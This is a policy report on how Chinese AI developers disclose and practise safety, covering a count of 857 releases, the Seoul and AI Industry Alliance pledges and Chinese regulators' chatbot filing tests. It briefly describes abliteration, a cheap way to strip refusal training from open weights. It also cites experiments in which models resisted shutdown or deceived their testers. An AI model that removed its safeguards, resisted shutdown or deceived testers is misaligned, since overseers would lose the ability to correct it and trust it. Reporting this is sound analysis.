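# Indirect routes for influencing the safety practice of Chinese AI developers

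## Chinese AI developers, their published safety record and the routes that might change it

Chinese companies make many of the AI models that programmers around the world download and build on. As these models grow more capable, researchers and governments worry particularly that someone might use one to prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or that people might lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer reliably steer, correct or shut it down. Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce such severe risks.

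Western researchers, journalists and officials often publicly criticise Chinese developers' safety practice. Industry pledges, Chinese regulators, state-backed institutes, independent evaluators, talks between scientists or governments, and foreign rules can also influence it. Each of these is a route, meaning a chain of people or institutions through which a safety demand or idea reaches a developer.

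### The developers and their open models

Nine companies lead the field in China. Four are large internet firms with other businesses besides AI: Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), ByteDance (owner of TikTok and maker of the Seed models), Tencent (owner of the messaging service WeChat) and Baidu (the search company). The other five are younger, and AI is their main business: DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (also called Zhipu, maker of GLM), MiniMax and StepFun. DeepSeek became famous abroad in early 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American systems. Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026 and has since raised around $4 billion more, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026), a post in a newsletter on AI in China.

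Most of these firms release open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can alter the model and run it on their own machines. Such models are often called "open source", but Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the term is imprecise because the developers seldom share the training data or code. Hall also cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

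Chinese labs' habit of releasing model weights goes back to the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They hurried to build their own language models, and many began with Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI. Baidu kept its models closed at first, then began releasing the weights of some flagship models. Chinese firms are behind the leading American labs, and a cheap model that customers can adapt will win users even if it performs slightly worse. Open models also suit Chinese industry because they let factories and logistics networks adopt AI at low cost, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

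Some engineers also see openness as a cause worth working for. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he was staying at the company because he believed the most advanced AI should reach everyone openly and cheaply. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his post, which went viral in China.

None of this commits the firms to staying open. In the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses that report.

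### What safety practice consists of

A developer that takes severe risks seriously tests its models for dangerous abilities and trains them to refuse harmful requests. It also runs guardrails, which are filters and checks around the models it hosts itself. It decides whether, when and in what form to release a model, and gives someone inside the company the authority to object. It discloses some of this to outsiders. A few developers put their rules in writing, as DeepSeek did in December 2026. A safety framework is a written policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model becomes too dangerous. A red line is a level of risk that the framework says the company must not cross.

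When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it ran a classifier and a reasoning monitor on its own service to catch harmful cyber activity. These safeguards do not cover people who download the open weights and run the model themselves. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which is fragile. The newsletter Inferential Gap describes a cheap technique called abliteration, which suppresses the internal patterns behind a refusal without retraining the model. Because the developer cannot recall the weights or watch how people use them, most of the safety work on an open-weight model has to happen before release. But many staff at Chinese labs, in conversations with the newsletter's author, placed responsibility for misuse on whoever deploys the model.

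Outsiders see mainly what a company discloses about its safety practice and have to infer the rest. They can misjudge it in either direction, since a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a reassuring score from a weak test.

### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has made the broadest count of Chinese developers' safety disclosures. In October 2026 it published a review of 857 model releases by the nine companies, dating from 2021 to 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, reports that the analysts found published safety results they could match to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). Nine of those (1.1% of all releases) had the result at or before launch. The analysts found no safety disclosure for 813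 releases.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, on the Russian news site SecurityLab, that 16 releases got their results only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. (The figures do not fully add up. Nine releases with results on time and 16 with late ones leave six of the 31 without a reported date. The 31 and the 813 also leave 13 releases unaccounted for, which may have come with some statement on safety but no result for that model.) Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, 93% had no published result, compared with about 96% of all releases. The nine documents that appeared on time were also thin, and only four of them covered behavioural safety. Just three documents included tests of a model's usefulness for cyberattacks or biological harm, and GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of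 that kind.

SemiAnalysis counted a safety disclosure only if it gave a concrete published result for a particular version of a model, on harmful answers, attempts to get round restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general promise would not count, nor would a test of the previous version. Neither Antipov nor China Economic Review explains what counted as a separate release. The nine firms average about 95 releases each, which suggests that the analysts counted sizes and variants of the same model separately. If they did, a safety report on the largest Qwen model would leave the smaller ones among the 813, and firms that release many variants would dominate the percentages. It is also unclear from either account whether the analysts searched Chinese-language pages. If they worked mainly in English, the true number of disclosures could be higher.

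Even a perfect search would measure only what companies disclose, and both accounts point out that companies may have tested in private. Outside bodies can also test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. Public AI services also go through a government review. Some companies may think it is not their place to publish. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and guessed, in the episode *Nathan Goes to China*, that companies and officials both see standard-setting as the government's job and would consider it overstepping for a company to issue its own framework. This is one visitor's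 guess, but it is consistent with how little the companies have published.

Other counts give quite different impressions, largely because they use a different unit. The same podcast reports that five of ten Chinese firms publish safety evaluations. A firm is included in the five if it has published one even once, but the SemiAnalysis data still counts its other releases as having no published evaluation. In a May 2026 post, Inferential Gap looked only at the latest launch material from eight leading developers and found no safety results in any of it.

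The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades developers worldwide, is a better guide to how far these firms trail American ones than the 857 releases, which are all Chinese. The three Chinese companies it assessed got a D or D-, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ or C. The index found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The Cognitive Revolution argues that without OpenAI and Anthropic most of the gap between the two countries would disappear.

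The count also ends around the time that Thorbecke saw leading Chinese companies getting more serious about safety. Her column of 1 December describes this change over the preceding weeks, with examples from Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. A percentage averaged over almost six years would show little of such a recent change.

### How much hold Western criticism has

Western public criticism probably has little effect on these companies. It has no legal force, and China lacks the community of safety-minded employees, campaigners and donors that can put pressure on an American lab with a poor safety record. The Chinese public is also more optimistic about AI. Inferential Gap cites a survey in which 83% of people in China saw more benefits than drawbacks, against 42% in the United States. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026)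 reports that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many there, and that people trust the state to shut AI down if necessary. Politics adds to the resistance. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", as Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Zhang observes that the Chinese engineers who know the American AI community best are starting to see only hostility to China in it. Moonshot did not respond even to independent researchers' critical evaluation of its Kimi K2.5. Western safety arguments do reach China, however. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* documents that Chinese outlets translate Western safety essays, often without the passages on the Communist Party. One big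 Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reports daily on the American safety debate, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, borrows research ideas and warnings from American labs in letters to his staff. Companies with many foreign users also have a reputation to protect abroad, and TikTok changed its content policies after bad press about its leaked moderation guidelines.

### Four questions for judging a route

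A company may read a warning without acting on it, or act for other reasons. A claim that a route has worked therefore needs answers to four questions: whether someone with a say over models or releases took in the message, whether the messenger had leverage over the firm through something it wants or fears, whether the firm's practice changed afterwards, and whether it would have changed anyway.

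Northlake is an invented start-up that releases open-weight models. In March, a state testing institute sends Northlake a private report showing that its current model, N2, gives usable help with writing malware. In July, Northlake releases N3 three weeks late, with a page of cyber test results. The institute tells a newspaper that this happened because of its report.

If Northlake's engineers wrote back with questions about the test cases, the message arrived. A thank-you note from the press office would be very weak evidence of that. The institute would have leverage over Northlake if state-owned banks required its certificate before buying AI software, but only for as long as Northlake wanted to sell to banks. It is hard to tell whether Northlake's practice changed. The page of results is new disclosure, but Northlake may have run the same tests on N2 without publishing the results, and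 it may have spent the three weeks fixing a server problem.

Northlake might have run the tests anyway. Suppose its largest foreign customer had demanded cyber tests in January, two months before the report, and a rival that never heard from the institute began publishing similar results the same summer. Both facts would be evidence against the institute's influence. But suppose also that N3's tests reuse the institute's own unusual set of malware tasks. It would then be fairest to split the credit, as is often necessary, between the customer for getting Northlake to test and the institute for shaping how it did so.

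In practice, several pressures act at once. Inferential Gap offers several explanations for Z.ai's greater interest in safety in 2026: growing evidence of dangerous capabilities, worry about legal and reputational risk, and money from its stock market listing. Thorbecke points to the debate abroad and to new plans in Beijing for AI legislation. When several companies change course within a few months, a shared cause is at least as plausible as each company having been persuaded separately. The best evidence for any single route is a detail that the other pressures would not have produced, such as a particular test, phrase or date.

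### The routes and what each relies on

Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that AI safety has to become a domestic priority for Chinese policymakers and cannot look like a foreign demand. There are already signs of this. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Several of the routes rely on Chinese people or institutions to deliver the message, which gives them an advantage over criticism from abroad even when the arguments are the same.

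Chinese companies have made voluntary pledges at an international summit in Seoul and through their own industry alliance. These pledges rely on a firm's wish to be seen keeping its word. Chinese regulators can legally delay or stop a public AI service. They are also working on tests, and *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a state-led benchmark for large models.

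State-backed institutes, such as CAICT and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), rely on their official standing and the value of their certificates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA, launched in February 2025, as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Independent evaluators have no official power and rely on the quality of their work and on companies' dislike of a poor ranking. The best known is Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise whose founder, Brian Tse, explains its work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

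Track 2 talks, which are unofficial dialogues between scientists, rely on personal trust and the participants' standing at home. Track 1 talks, between governments, rely on each state's ability to make its companies follow what it agrees to. Foreign rules work by controlling access to something a company wants, such as customers in the European Union, investors on a stock exchange or publication in a scientific journal. Language affects all these routes, because a demand written in English has to be translated accurately before a Chinese developer can act on it, and foreigners looking for a safety report may never find one published in Chinese.

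## What Chinese developers promised in Seoul and through the AI Industry Alliance

Voluntary pledges are not legally binding. They can still change what a company does if outsiders can tell whether it has kept its word, if somebody asks for proof, and if it would lose something it values by breaking the promise, such as customers, investors or a ministry's goodwill. The wording matters a lot because outsiders can check whether a developer has published a particular document by a particular date, but not whether it has taken safety seriously.

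Evidence that companies kept such pledges has been weak elsewhere. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined AI companies' promises to the US government in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They concluded that companies should proactively disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify.

A few Chinese developers joined an international pledge of this kind that began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In December 2024, many more signed a domestic pledge from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the government.

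### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations had agreed to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The only Chinese one was Z.ai, which signed under its older name, Zhipu.ai. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

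Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Under the framework, the company has to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It has to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it arrived at them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and check how close each model comes. It also has to describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one anyway. If no safeguard lowers the risk enough, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

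The remaining clauses, on accountability, commit each signatory to assign people and money to this work, report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking it. The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

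The duty to stop is especially demanding for a developer of open-weight models. Suppose a company decides that a model is intolerable if it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and tests show that its unfinished model nearly can. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and filters them on its own website. These safeguards might bring the risk below the threshold if the company sells access only through that website, but neither will hold if it publishes the weights. It would then have to withhold the weights or find a way to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.

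Signatories have some discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate. It can withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information, though it should still share them with trusted bodies such as that government. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence, so a company some months behind the leaders could argue that its models do not count. But it is still bound by its promise to publish a framework, whatever it decides about a particular model.

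### Three Chinese signatories and no frameworks

The organisers wanted more Chinese companies to sign and approached them before the summit, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Singer adds that the others' absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest, but it is unclear why only Z.ai accepted. One possible factor is that Z.ai regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The other companies may have been reluctant to sign a foreign text before there was a Chinese one. This would fit a pattern that Singer describes in Chinese AI policy, of launching a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining the international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative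 two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British-led summit in November 2023.

Two more Chinese companies joined on Friday, 7 February 2025, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the Chinese companies as MiniMax and 01.AI, a developer of open models founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened the following Monday, so the new signatories had only the weekend to write one if they took the deadline literally.

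The British government's official list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), doesn't track whether they have kept their promises. The page's history has one entry for the original publication and one for the names added in February 2025. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an unofficial record of which companies have published safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published no framework: Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, the French developer Mistral, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

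All three Chinese signatories were therefore ten months late, compared with three of the other 17 (or five, if IBM's and Samsung's documents do not count). Three companies are a small sample, and Mistral also failed, so the problem is not limited to Chinese companies. In October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) had also found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its commitments.

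METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that published frameworks tend to name the abilities that would make a model severely dangerous and describe how the company will secure the weights and prevent misuse. They also include conditions under which the company would halt a release. Without such a document from Z.ai, nobody outside the company can tell what test result, if any, would make it hold back a model.

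The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, recorded no published framework from Z.ai, almost sixteen months after the deadline. It also found none from DeepSeek, whose policy came out only in December, or from Alibaba, but neither company had promised one in Seoul. The index did not cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

Thirteen days after that cut-off, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. The US government's AI testing centre judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release (CAISI, 2026). Closed American models may still have been better, so Z.ai could claim that GLM-5.2 was not a frontier model, though that would be an odd claim from a company at the front of its field. Z.ai's safety work has since become more visible, notably in the staged release of GLM-5.3, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety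 in China* covered in September 2026.

Z.ai is generally willing to make safety statements. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found no other signatories among the leaders of the eight developers it checked. But signing a statement about a future technology places little burden on a company, whereas a framework would limit what it could do with its next release.

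Z.ai also seems to have suffered little for breaking its Seoul promise. METR and the Future of Life Institute named the company, but in English-language publications that few of its Chinese customers are likely to read. It still listed on the stock market and later raised more money. Some investors may have asked privately about the missing framework, but they still invested.

### The AI Industry Alliance's commitments

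On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. CAICT, the state think tank that tests models, drafted the commitments and runs the alliance's secretariat. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), so companies that signed this "self-regulation" pledge were making a promise to a body just below a ministry.

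AGORA's English text of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the companies under their legal names, some translated literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". ByteDance signed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine, and Z.ai, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also signed. Of China's nine leading developers, only Moonshot and StepFun are missing. The other signatories are Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom.

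They made six commitments:

1. Set up a safety team with a designated leader and manage risks throughout development and deployment. This includes setting "realistic safety risk baselines" and taking appropriate safety measures when releasing open-source models.
2. Red-team every model before releasing or updating it. For large models, test general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
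3. Protect training data against poisoning (deliberate corruption), encrypt business and user data, and stop models from leaking it.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, stage mock attacks against them and keep an emergency plan.
5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it is meant to be used, what its limits are and what risks it may carry.
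6. Research frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

The AIIA list overlaps considerably with the Seoul commitments but is weakest on the most demanding Seoul requirements. The table lists each Seoul requirement with its nearest equivalent in the AIIA text.

| Seoul requirement | Nearest AIIA commitment | How close they are |
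|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures (5) | No single document and no date |
| I. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training; consider outside evaluations | Manage risks across the life cycle (1); red-team before release (2) | Close, but the AIIA text does not mention outside evaluators |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how near models are | Set "realistic" risk baselines (1) | Loose; no link to severe risks |
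| III. Explain which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | Outline measures for identifying and reducing risk (1) | Similar wording, with no threshold to measure against |
| IV. Halt development or release if risk stays too high | None | Missing |
| V. Keep improving the methods | A general promise in the preamble to keep improving | Loose |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Designate a leader and a specialised team (1) | Close; the AIIA text is more concrete |
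| VII. Report publicly on implementation and give the home government more detail | Disclose safety measures, limits and risks (5) | Fairly close on the public part |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders check the company | A general acceptance of oversight in the preamble | Mostly missing |

In other areas the AIIA text is more demanding than the Seoul commitments. It covers data and infrastructure security in far more detail, and it applies to all of a company's AI models, so no signatory can exempt itself by claiming to be behind the frontier. It also mentions open-source releases, which the Seoul commitments do not single out. Many signatories publish their weights, so this could have been the most useful line in the document, but the text lets each company decide which measures are appropriate.

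A "baseline" in the AIIA text can be just a minimum standard that a company sets for itself, and the text attaches no consequences to missing it. A Seoul threshold is a limit on risk, with consequences for a company whose model exceeds it. CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) gives some indication of how companies have understood baselines. Its Chinese example of a company setting red lines and bottom lines is Alibaba, which has specified compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. Its example of limits on frontier risks is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAICT would probably have used a comparable policy from a Chinese signatory if it had known of one.

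Singer suggests that the government's economic priorities may explain the missing red lines. Beijing wants AI to lift growth, and after its earlier crackdown on technology companies it may have wanted to avoid anything that looked like a new restriction. The breadth of the membership could be another reason. A bioweapons threshold has little relevance to China Mobile or to Megvii, a computer vision company, and a text that 17 such different companies can all sign will tend towards their common concerns, such as data security. The omission could also reflect how CAICT understood the Seoul commitments. Its 2026 report summarises them in one sentence, which mentions testing before release but neither thresholds nor the duty to stop.

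### What the companies disclosed

The AIIA pledge has one clear advantage over the Seoul commitments, because CAICT, an influential Chinese state think tank, asked the signatories for evidence. It told them to send details by 15 March 2025 of how they were implementing the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to two American frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Only weeks earlier, the Paris deadline had passed without a framework from any Chinese company.

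The results appeared in July 2025 on a website run by CAICT and the AIIA. Eighteen companies contributed, and the site described 43 practices under the six commitments, on subjects such as team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. A reader commenting on Elmgren and colleagues' article listed DeepSeek as a contributor. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the descriptions brief and "relatively generic", with little detail on what any individual company does.

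The exercise also seems to have been fairly light. If each of the eighteen companies had given one example for each of the six commitments, the site would have had 108 entries. It had 43, or between two and three per company if each entry came from only one company, though some may have represented several. A description of a red-teaming method also does not show what the red team found. The fifth commitment, on transparency, does not call for test results, so a company could honour it fully without publishing results for any of its models. This helps explain why Inferential Gap found no safety results in developers' launch material in May 2026, well over a year after most of the leading companies had signed.

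Nobody independent has checked the 43 descriptions. In July 2025, CAICT said it would follow up through disclosure and "test verification" (CAICT's statement on the World AI Conference, 2025). Its January 2026 report still described such testing as a future step, and said that trials in controlled settings and work with third parties could ensure that companies' disclosures were true. In proposing this sensible plan, CAICT also admits that the disclosures rest on the companies' own word.

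CAICT's closeness to the companies makes it an awkward auditor. It wrote the pledge, runs their alliance, and thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their help with the 2026 report. CAICT can get answers that METR cannot, but it may be reluctant to embarrass the companies by publishing a list of those that failed to reply.

### The July 2025 update and later work

CAICT presented a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. This time the pledge came in the name of the CnAISDA network, with CAICT still in charge. (Observers disagree over whether this was a second round that companies had to sign afresh.)

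The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. A new seventh commits companies to international exchanges on risk assessment, public education and training in AI skills. The sixth, on frontier safety, now includes assessing and preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". This brings it a little closer to the severe risks covered in Seoul, though Concordia AI points out that the text does not define the term. The new version also drops the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". That last phrase was the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control, the other main danger besides misuse. Dropping it may just have been tidying up. The people presenting the text knew about the problem, since CAICT's own 2026 report discusses experiments in which models resisted being shut down or deceived their testers.

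By then five more companies had signed: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading model developer. CAICT still gave the total as 22 in January 2026, so apparently no one else had joined, and Moonshot and StepFun remained outside. Moonshot's absence matters most because its models are well known abroad and CAICT had no pledge to hold it to.

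Other initiatives have built on the original. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports that CAICT launched a safety initiative for open-source models at the same conference, with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. They ask developers to set safety standards, secure their infrastructure, encourage responsible use and cooperate internationally, which adds little to the vague line on open source in the first commitment.

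The alliance's work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, looks more practical. Thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments. Later, when the agent program OpenClaw spread quickly in China and raised security fears, the AIIA focused on the cloud companies whose servers many people use to run such programs. It collected good practices from these companies and ran security tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This approach has an advantage over the general pledge because a cloud company can change the settings for all its customers at once, and a tester can check whether it has done so. However, the risks involved are mostly ordinary security problems rather than the catastrophes that the Seoul commitments were meant to prevent.

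### Convergence, or a shared vocabulary

A month after the AIIA commitments were released, Singer saw them as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. He bases much of his case on the wording, which he thinks was directly inspired by Seoul. The Seoul commitments ask companies to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the AIIA text has "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both also commit companies to using AI against the great problems facing society. These are close matches in texts written seven months apart, even allowing for the overlap expected between any two documents on AI safety. CAICT's request to signatories shows that it was also reading the American frameworks. It is reasonable to conclude that ideas from Seoul reached Chinese companies through the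 AIIA, including companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba that never signed the Seoul commitments.

In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish frameworks. Two signed, but neither had published a framework by the end of the year. In a later article, Singer, Elmgren and Guest were more cautious and treated actual compliance as the thing to watch.

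Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, rejects the idea of convergence more firmly and calls it "imagined". In his view, Chinese officials and companies use "AI safety" to mean something that puts the Communist Party's political security first. He points to generative AI standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025, after more than a year of preparation. They require developers to keep at least 2,000 red-teaming questions covering 31 risks and to update them monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of risks. Ten of the 17 AIIA signatories contributed to these standards. Colville also asked models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. The Z.ai and DeepSeek models gave stock answers about the government's good work and named no programme. Alibaba's model named some, but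 its answer also included praise for government policy.

This is good evidence that Chinese regulators count political censorship as part of AI safety, but weaker evidence about the pledge. A company can censor its chatbot and also test it for bioweapons risks. Companies have to meet the regulator's standards to launch a chatbot in China, whatever they have signed elsewhere, and the AIIA text contains nothing about political content. If CAICT wanted only censorship, it would also have had little reason to recommend OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which are about weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control.

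However, Colville's evidence weakens the case that the pledge changed anything. The second commitment is to red-team models before release, and companies were already preparing to do a kind of red-teaming for the regulator. A signatory could have met the commitment as written by describing its censorship tests on CAICT's website, with no new work on severe risks. To show that the pledge had its own effect, a company would have to point to a test that the regulator did not require, and the descriptions on the site are too generic for outsiders to find one.

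In early 2026, people in the industry argued that critics should not hold Chinese firms to Western standards, because the firms had their own methods of reducing AI risks, as The Star reported in *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). This argument has some force for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never agreed in Seoul to publish a framework and could be judged more fairly on how well they have kept the AIIA commitments. It does not apply to Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, because they signed the Seoul text themselves.

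Western companies are not an ideal benchmark either. In late 2025, all five American developers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had published frameworks, but implementation ranged from substantial to unclear. By the summer of 2026, according to the institute's newer index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line, a duty the AIIA left out. They are still easier to hold to account than Z.ai, because they published their original promises.

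The International AI Safety Report 2026, a large scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites the commitments of the 17 AIIA signatories, and China Daily reported this approvingly. Such recognition for signing gives companies less reason to do the harder work of proving that they have complied.

The pledge probably influences companies mainly because the government might later turn it into regulation. Singer recalls that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A developer that remembers this has good reason to treat a vague promise to the AIIA as an early draft of a regulation. CAICT has started work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, with specific requirements for a company's organisation, processes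 and risk controls. These requirements cover roughly the same topics as the first AIIA commitment. CAICT's short description of the standard doesn't mention thresholds for severe risk or a duty to hold back a model that exceeds them.

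## How Chinese regulators shape developers' safety work

A company that breaks the AI Industry Alliance's pledge risks little more than embarrassment, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, can keep a company's chatbot off the Chinese market. So far the CAC has used this power mostly to control what chatbots tell people. But since 2024, experts working under its guidance have also written about AI that escapes human control, and other ministries have begun to regulate AI research and the export of large models. Developers will not have to act on these newer concerns until officials make them a condition for launching or exporting a model.

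### The filing for public AI services

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. A stricter first draft would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that this would have set Chinese companies back by months. Many of them had built on Llama, which was trained on Reddit, Wikipedia and other sites that carry material censored in China. The final version asks companies to use lawful sources and take effective steps to improve their data.

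Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing. This covers practically every general-purpose chatbot. The process usually runs like this:

1. The company tests its model against a standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, or pays an outside firm to do it. It writes up the results in a security assessment report.
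2. It sends the report to the CAC's office in its province, along with its user agreement, its instructions to data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model.
4. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again and makes the final decision. Accepted services get a filing number and appear on a public list.

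A company that builds an app on a model the CAC has already accepted only has to register with the provincial office. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It has accepted more since. Most of these services do not come from leading developers, so the total mainly reflects how many Chinese organisations have launched a chatbot.

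TC260 set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Of the 31 risks that the test questions must cover, eight concern "core socialist values" (these range from subversion and separatism to violence and pornography) and nine concern discrimination. The rest concern unfair business practices, other people's rights (such as privacy), and accuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. Under the 2024 document, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the question bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics. Reviewers also read at least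 4,000 pieces of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.

None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it would resist being shut down. In the 2024 document, TC260 asked developers to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it attached no test or pass mark to this request. The first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, still dealt with current harms and left out frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

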